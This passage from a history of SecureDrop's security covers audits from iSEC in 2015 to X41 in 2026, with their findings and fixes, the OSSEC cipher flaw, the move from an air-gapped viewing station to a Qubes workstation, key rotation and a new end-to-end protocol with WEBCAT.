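Freedom of the Press Foundation later wrote that defence in depth had kept the flaw from affecting any existing newsroom. This describes the risk from outsiders fairly but is less convincing about insiders. A journalist who already had the key could apparently have become an administrator, and Cure53 had warned about rogue journalists sixteen months earlier.

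FPF's policy was to audit major releases, such as 0.2 and 0.3, and to use minor ones only for fixes. In July 2015 it said it had commissioned the next audit early because of the April flaw, but Timm had written on 23 March, nine days before the flaw became public, that FPF had already asked iSEC to examine the new components. The flaw therefore cannot have been the original reason for the audit, though it may have made it more urgent or changed its focus. FPF also did its own search of the code for similar mistakes. It dropped its earlier promise to use a different team each time and chose iSEC again, which gave it testers who already knew the code.

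### iSEC Partners again, May and June 2015

The second iSEC test ran from 24 May to 5 June 2015 and covered version 0.3.3. Two consultants spent four person-weeks on it, and a third helped without pay in the second week (Salas and Leon, 2015, *Freedom of the Press SecureDrop Configuration Review & Application Penetration Test*). The white-box test concentrated on the new login system and server hardening. Attacks on the hardware and on Tor itself were out of scope.

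The testers reported ten findings and rated all of them difficult to exploit. An "informational" finding poses no immediate risk but is worth fixing as good practice.

| Finding | Severity | iSEC's short-term advice |
|---|---|---|
| The servers download packages without encryption | Medium | Accept the risk |
| Logging out does not end a journalist's session on the server | Low | Accept the risk |
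| The login page reveals which usernames exist | Low | Accept the risk |
| One firewall rule cancels the limit on remote login attempts | Informational | Reorder the rules |
| A leftover debugging line prints passwords | Informational | Delete the line |
| The firewall lets through anything that no rule covers | Informational | Block it by default |
| OSSEC uses weak cryptography | Informational | Accept the risk until OSSEC changes |
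| Extremely long passwords can overload the server | Informational | Limit their length |
| The web server has a permission it does not need | Informational | Remove the permission |
| Alert emails carry SecureDrop's name in their headers | Informational | Use less conspicuous names |

The medium finding was that SecureDrop's servers downloaded Ubuntu and Tor packages, the bundles in which Linux systems receive software, over unencrypted connections. Each package has a digital signature, so an attacker could not alter one unnoticed. But SecureDrop's servers requested a distinctive combination of packages, so someone watching traffic near Ubuntu's download servers could have identified the SecureDrop servers and listed their network addresses, which onion services are supposed to hide.

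An attacker who could interfere with the connection could also tell the server that no updates were available, or block one particular update, and the server would keep running software with a known flaw without reporting an error. In the worst case, a bug in the download program might let the attacker run code on the server. Researchers found such a bug in 2019, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Releases* records a fix for new installations in version 0.11.1. In 2015 Ubuntu offered few, if any, encrypted download sites, so iSEC advised FPF to accept the risk for the time being and eventually to offer all the packages through an onion service.

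Version 0.3.4, released in July 2015, implemented all of iSEC's short-term solutions, as FPF announced. For four of the ten findings, including all three that iSEC had rated above informational, the short-term solution was to accept the risk. Accepting the risk was reasonable for the two login problems, because an attacker would need the secret key to reach the login page. FPF filed the long-term recommendations as work for later releases.

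Several of the findings also resembled earlier ones. In 2013 Cure53 had suggested keeping session data on the server, which would have let the server end a journalist's session at logout. FPF had removed identifying headers from alert emails after the 2014 audit, but in 2015 the headers still gave the sender as "monitor.securedrop". All three commercial tests found faults in the firewall rules, though less serious ones each time. Salas and Leon recommended regression tests, which automatically check that a new version has not undone an old protection.

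### The weak cryptography in OSSEC

When FPF published the audit in July 2015, it blacked out the finding about OSSEC, the Monitor Server's intrusion-detection program. The flaw was in OSSEC's code, so it also affected other OSSEC users, and iSEC wanted to give the maintainers time to fix it.

OSSEC encrypted the messages between the two servers with Blowfish, a cipher that works on short blocks of data. It chained the blocks together, so that each encrypted block depended on the one before:

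C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ IV), and then Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁).

Here P is a block of the message, C is the encrypted block, E is encryption with the shared key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The first block has no block before it, so the method needs a starting value, the IV, which should be random and new for every message. OSSEC always used the same IV. Two messages that began with the same text therefore began with the same encrypted blocks, and an eavesdropper could tell that the beginnings matched without decrypting them.

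OSSEC also had no reliable way to detect tampering with its messages. Each message included a hash of its contents, but the hash did not cover parts such as the padding, which an attacker might have been able to alter. If the attacker could also tell which altered messages the Monitor Server accepted, they might have been able to decrypt messages piece by piece. iSEC did not build a working attack.

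By December 2015, the maintainers had known about the flaw for nearly six months without fixing it. They agreed to let NCC Group publish the details, and Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) released the full report in the hope that other programmers would help. FPF argued that a properly installed SecureDrop was not vulnerable, because these messages travel only between the two servers, behind the hardware firewall. An eavesdropper would already have to be inside that network. FPF said it was considering alternatives to OSSEC, but SecureDrop's current documentation still lists it.

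### The offline computer becomes the easier target

Salas and Leon thought that SecureDrop's hardening put it "well above industry standards", so they expected attackers to look for weaknesses elsewhere. The Application Server does little with a submission except encrypt and store it, so there are few ways to attack it with a malicious file. But the Secure Viewing Station has to decompress and open the file, which may be an image, a video, a PDF or an office document. The programs that open these formats are large and complicated, and any of them may have a flaw that a malicious file can exploit.

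The viewing station was also less well protected than the server. It ran Tails, which lacked the grsecurity protections and provided only limited isolation between programs. Cure53 had already encountered a weakness in Tails in 2013, when a new release allowed websites to learn a computer's local network address. FPF could harden its own server software on its own schedule, but it depended on the Tails project for the viewing station.

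Malware could spread from the viewing station even though it was offline, because files were moved on USB sticks that could also carry malware. The station usually had permanent storage, where malware could survive a restart. A device that looks like a USB stick may also contain something else, such as a Wi-Fi card or a keyboard that types commands. Salas and Leon preferred write-once discs for transfers and suggested making the permanent storage read-only after installation. They estimated that an attack through the viewing station would take extensive work but that a dedicated attacker could do it.

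FPF agreed and made the journalists' Tails computers and the air-gapped workflow its main priority for the rest of 2015. It later decided to replace the viewing station.

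## Releases and audits since 2016: the server and the journalist's workstation

Replacing the viewing station took FPF most of a decade. Throughout that time, newsrooms' servers automatically installed whatever FPF signed and published, so each newsroom depended on FPF's release process as well as on the code.

### How a release reaches a newsroom

The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) publishes SecureDrop's code under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Anyone may read, copy and change the code, but anyone who runs a changed version as an online service must offer its users the changed code. FPF pays for development partly with donations and offers newsrooms support contracts, according to its *SecureDrop looking back at 2025*. Outside organisations have paid for some of the audits, and FPF pays people who report flaws.

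FPF signs each release with a private key, and newsrooms' machines check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who stole the private key and also took over FPF's download server could send malicious code to every newsroom. FPF therefore keeps the private key offline, where only a few trusted people can use it. According to SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.12.8 to 2.12.9*, an administrator who updates the newsroom's tools by hand should check every character of the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key.

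On 10 September 2026 the SecureDrop team announced that it would replace the key it had used since 2021. The team described the change as routine and not a response to any incident. It created the new key on an air-gapped computer and gave it to some of the maintainers in person.

A server can't check a signature from a key it has never received, so the change takes several steps, none of which newsrooms have to do themselves. During the rest of 2026, updates signed with the old key deliver the new one. From early 2027 the team will sign with the new key, and later updates will remove the old one.

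The new key would not withstand an attack by a large quantum computer, because some operating systems that SecureDrop supports cannot yet check quantum-resistant signatures. Signatures need this protection less urgently than encryption does. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but a forged signature is useful only while machines still trust the key.

Signatures don't protect newsrooms from SecureDrop's own developers. Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, pointed out that SecureDrop's threat model leaves out its developers, who could plant a flaw that looks like a mistake. The Elliptic TAO Team had accused FPF of doing that in 2015, without evidence of intent. Femmer and Sesterhenn also found that developers had not signed every change to the code, which makes it harder to establish who made the unsigned changes.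 FPF is introducing stricter rules on signing.

### The server from 1.0 to 2.16

In 2017 FPF's engineers found a flaw that had been in SecureDrop for three years. It affected the installation process, so an attacker could have used it only while a newsroom was setting up its servers. The Intercept, a news site that uses SecureDrop, reinstalled its system anyway and explained why in *Why we reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017). The flaw would have been present when iSEC tested the software in 2015, but it was not among iSEC's ten findings.

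These later releases made the main changes to the server's security:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 17 September 2019 | Supports version 3 onion addresses |
| 1.2.0 | 3 December 2019 | Lets newsrooms turn off file uploads |
| 1.8.0 | 11 March 2021 | Supports Ubuntu 20.04 |
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | Drops version 2 onion addresses |
| 2.5.0 | 18 October 2022 | Keeps journalists' login sessions on the server |
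| 2.7.0 | 7 November 2023 | Replaces GnuPG with Sequoia for encryption |
| 2.10.0 | 18 September 2024 | Repairs the flaws found in the 2024 audit |
| 2.12.8 | 8 May 2025 | Completes the rollout of Ubuntu 24.04 |
| 2.15.0 | 16 April 2026 | Enables the connection that the new journalist application needs |

Version 2 onion addresses had 16 characters and relied on cryptography that had become weak. Some Tor relays could also collect unpublished version 2 addresses, a particular problem for the Journalist Interface, whose address newsrooms keep private. Version 3 fixed both problems, and Freedom of the Press Foundation added support for it in SecureDrop 1.0. Each newsroom had to publish a new address for its sources, so SecureDrop supported both versions for almost two years.

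The session change in 2.5.0 let the server end a journalist's session at logout, which fixed a problem that FPF had left open after iSEC's 2015 test.

Version 2.7.0 replaced GnuPG with Sequoia as the software that encrypts every submission. Sequoia is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, GnuPG's language.

Earlier changes of operating system had required administrators to take each server offline and reinstall it. In 2025 FPF automated the move to Ubuntu 24.04, so most newsrooms didn't have to do anything. In *The point release that upgrades your entire OS*, the SecureDrop engineer legoktm (2025) joked that the update replaced the whole operating system but only changed the version number from 2.12.3 to 2.12.4, which usually means a small fix. FPF upgraded the servers in stages, which limited the damage if something went wrong. The upgrade covered all Application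 Servers by 5 May, according to FPF. It then extended to 20% of Monitor Servers on 6 May, 40% the next day and all of them on 8 May.

The current server release is 2.16.2, of 29 October 2026.

### The 2024 server audit

7ASecurity, a security testing firm, examined the server in May and June 2024 with money from the Open Technology Fund. Seven auditors spent 52 working days on it, far more than the four person-weeks of iSEC's 2015 test. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) divides the work into seven packages:

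- the server's code, including the new encryption library
- the way FPF builds and delivers the software
- a realistic installation, with its firewall and settings
- the two websites and the interface that other programs use
- FPF's package repositories, tested from outside
- the server's handling of private data
- the threat model

The auditors found three vulnerabilities. The most serious, rated medium, affected two-factor login. When an administrator adds a user, the Journalist Interface shows a QR code containing the secret that the user's phone uses to generate login codes. The page checked that the visitor was an administrator, but not whether they should still be able to see that secret. A malicious administrator could therefore view another administrator's QR code and generate the same login codes.

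The attacker would still have needed the other administrator's passphrase. Administrators can set new passphrases for other users, but the victim would probably notice when the old one stopped working. Copying the two-factor secret would have changed nothing visible to the victim. Like the April 2015 flaw, this one came from a missing check on a page for managing users, but this time an outsider with only a journalist's account could not exploit it.

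One of the two low-severity flaws let a malicious website log users out of SecureDrop. The other let any program on the Application Server read and change data in Redis, a small database, without a password. FPF fixed all three in version 2.10.0, and 7ASecurity confirmed that the fixes worked.

7ASecurity also made 15 hardening recommendations, for weaknesses that usually matter only when combined with another flaw or unusual access. It rated six of these medium, so a count of "one medium and two low" makes the result look slightly better than it was. One of the six concerned the server's own firewall, where all three earlier commercial tests had also found faults.

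Another was that the servers' disks were not fully encrypted. Disk encryption normally requires someone to type a passphrase when a machine starts, which is impractical for servers that restart every night. The auditors also wanted better protection against floods of traffic, a weakness since DeadDrop.

This was the fifth published audit of the SecureDrop server and, counting two earlier audits of the journalist's workstation, the seventh overall. Freedom of the Press Foundation called it SecureDrop's sixth audit, and seems to have left out one of the workstation audits.

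In 2014, FPF promised to have every major version audited before newsrooms installed it. But it published no outside audit of the server between iSEC's in 2015 and 7ASecurity's in 2024. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both came out in those nine years, apparently without an audit. The change to Sequoia was audited, but only six months after newsrooms received it.

### One laptop in place of two

During those years FPF was also building the SecureDrop Workstation and had it audited twice. The workstation runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a laptop into virtual machines called qubes. Each qube behaves like a separate computer, with its own programs and files, and can exchange data with other qubes only if the system's rules allow it.

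One qube connects to the newsroom's server through Tor and downloads the encrypted submissions. It passes them to a second qube, which has no network connection and runs the journalist's application. A third, also offline, holds the private key and decrypts submissions on request without sharing the key. When the journalist opens a document, Qubes creates a new offline qube just for viewing it and destroys that qube when the journalist closes the document.

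Unlike the old viewing station, this temporary qube holds neither the private key nor documents from other sources, so an attacker who takes it over with a malicious file gains much less. The workstation is also easier to keep secure because it can update itself. SecureDrop Workstation 1.9.2, released on 1 December 2026, replaced the version of Fedora Linux in its qubes shortly before support for that version ended.

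The workstation also saves journalists from carrying each file between computers, a chore that the Washington researchers had feared they would skip.

The drawback is that isolation now depends on software instead of a physical gap. The private key and the network connection are on the same laptop, so a flaw in Qubes or in the rules between qubes could let a malicious file send data off the laptop. On an air-gapped computer, the file would need hardware or a person to carry the data out.

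SecureDrop's *Advisory* of 19 November 2026 describes a flaw of this kind. The workstation automatically connects USB drives to one offline qube and printers to another. Because of a mistake in the rules, malware that took over either qube could also connect to other devices in the laptop, such as a webcam or Bluetooth adapter. It might have been able to send data out through a Bluetooth adapter.

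The developers knew of no attacks and fixed the flaw in version 1.9.1. They rated it high severity because confidentiality matters so much to SecureDrop, although it scored only 6.3 out of 10 on the standard scale. They also advised administrators to disable unnecessary devices in the laptop's basic settings, if the laptop allows it. The instructions for the old viewing station required administrators to remove the wireless and Bluetooth cards.

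The exchange is probably good for most newsrooms, but one that expects an intelligence agency to attack it using unpublished flaws has more reason to want the physical separation.

### Include Security and Trail of Bits

The security firm Include Security carried out the first workstation audit in November 2018, when the workstation was still an early prototype.

About two years later, *The New York Times* paid for a larger audit by Trail of Bits, another security firm. Two engineers spent six person-weeks on it and reported one high-severity finding, six medium, seven low and twelve informational, according to SecurityWeek's *SecureDrop Workstation Gets Post-Audit Security Refresh*. By then a few newsrooms were trying out the workstation.

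The high-severity finding was that the journalist's application used file names supplied by the server to decide where to save downloaded submissions, and in two places did not properly check whether a name pointed outside the intended folder. Someone who controlled the server could therefore have placed files elsewhere in the application's qube, which might have let them run their own code there.

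The flaw could have helped an attacker who had already broken into the Application Server get into part of the journalist's laptop. FPF fixed this flaw and the six medium-severity ones, and Trail of Bits checked the fixes.

The auditors were unable to break into the workstation directly from the internet, but they did not treat that as proof that nobody could. FPF hoped to make the workstation generally available within the year, but it stayed in the pilot stage until 2024.

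### The new Inbox and the X41 audit

The application that Trail of Bits tested had started as a prototype, and its design made new features slow to build. In July 2025 Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) began rewriting it from scratch as SecureDrop Inbox. FPF's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming* explains that the new application uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Signal's desktop application also uses Electron. The framework makes development faster but brings some of the risks of a web browser. For example, code hidden in a message might run when the journalist reads it.

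FPF had the German firm X41 D-Sec audit the Inbox before releasing it. X41's two testers, Femmer and Sesterhenn, spent 16 person-days on the audit in February 2026. They had the source code, about 20,000 lines including tests, and two laptops with the whole system installed. They examined the Inbox and how it works with the other qubes, but did not look for new flaws in Electron or Qubes itself.

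Femmer and Sesterhenn reported four vulnerabilities, one medium and three low. X41 and FPF published the results in April 2026.

| Finding | Severity | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controlling the network qube may read journalists' replies | Medium | Not fixed |
| The same attacker can delete and change data | Low | Not fixed |
| Documents from different sources can share a qube during printing | Low | Partly fixed |
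| The application does not filter certain control characters | Low | Fixed, and downgraded to informational |

The first two findings had the same cause. Data passing between the server and the Inbox was not signed, so an attacker who controlled the network qube could change it undetected. The attacker could impersonate a source and might then receive a journalist's reply. X41 thought this qube would be very difficult to take over. Freedom of the Press Foundation stressed that neither finding would let an attacker recover submissions, and said it would fix both in later versions. The fixes also require changes to the server. SecureDrop Inbox 1.7.0, released in September 2026, stopped the server from changing some kinds of data, which may limit such tampering but does not replace signatures.

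The workstation used the same qube to convert documents for printing throughout a session, so if a journalist printed documents from several sources, a malicious document could have altered the others. FPF asked X41 to raise this problem from an informational note to a vulnerability. X41's summary describes it as fully mitigated, but its table of findings lists it as partly fixed, and FPF agrees with the table. FPF moved printing to a separate qube and plans to clean documents before printing them with Dangerzone, its tool for turning risky files into safe PDFs. The new printing qube was one of the two qubes affected by the flaw of November 2026.

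X41 also listed 26 informational findings, though it later withdrew three. FPF fixed ten of the others before release, including one about checking file paths, the same area as the high-severity flaw in the old application. Several of the unfixed findings come from SecureDrop's basic design, such as the encryption of submissions on the server.

FPF has since released the Inbox, moving journalists to it through an automatic update and keeping the old application available for a month as a fallback. SecureDrop Inbox reached version 1.8.0 on 3 December 2026. FPF had promised to have major changes audited before newsrooms received them, and it did so at least for this rewrite.

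### Encrypting before the upload

FPF has responded to the design problems with a new protocol, a set of rules for how sources, journalists and the server exchange messages. The source's browser would encrypt each message before sending it, so the server would never have a readable copy. The source would derive their keys from a passphrase at each visit, one of the two options Robinson and Zhu proposed in 2015.

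The protocol also hides who is writing to whom. Today the server keeps an account for each source and can tell which messages belong to that source. The new server would hold messages without accounts or names, which makes it hard for people to find the messages meant for them. The design that FPF published in 2024 solves this with a form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The exchange uses a public value g, chosen so that raising it to a secret power is easy but working out the power from the result is infeasible.

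Each recipient has a secret number f and publishes F = gᶠ. The sender picks a random number x and attaches two values to the encrypted message:

X = gˣ and Z = Fˣ.

When someone asks for messages, the server picks a new random number r. For each message it sends Xʳ, along with the message's identifier encrypted under a key made from Zʳ. The intended recipient can calculate the same key, because

(Xʳ)ᶠ = gˣʳᶠ = Zʳ.

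Nobody else can decrypt the identifier. The server does the same work for everyone and adds dummy entries, so its replies are always the same size and it can't detect whether a visitor has any messages. However, it must process every stored message for each request, and the visitor's computer must try to decrypt every entry in the reply. This would be impractical for a large email service but is practical for a newsroom that deletes old messages.

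An early version of the protocol went through a preliminary outside review. FPF then worked with researchers at ETH Zurich to prove the protocol's security properties mathematically. FPF engineer Cory Myers and ETH Zurich's Felix Linker presented the work to the Usable Formal Methods Research Group at an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in November 2025, and Berra, Linker and colleagues published their paper in 2026. Newsrooms can't use the protocol yet.

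Even with a proven protocol, someone who controls the server could send the browser an altered encryption program. FPF is developing WEBCAT to prevent this. A site's developers sign a list of the site's files, and an extension in the visitor's browser checks what the server sends against that list. If a file doesn't match, the extension blocks the page. An attacker who controls the server could still take the site down, but couldn't replace the encryption program unnoticed.

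Freedom of the Press Foundation has asked volunteers to test an early (alpha) version. Sources would need the WEBCAT extension in Tor Browser, and Robinson and Zhu had warned that an extension used only by SecureDrop's sources would make them stand out. The foundation hopes that other websites will adopt WEBCAT too, which would give people other reasons to install it. Sources would also have to leave JavaScript on, after more than a decade of advice to turn it off.
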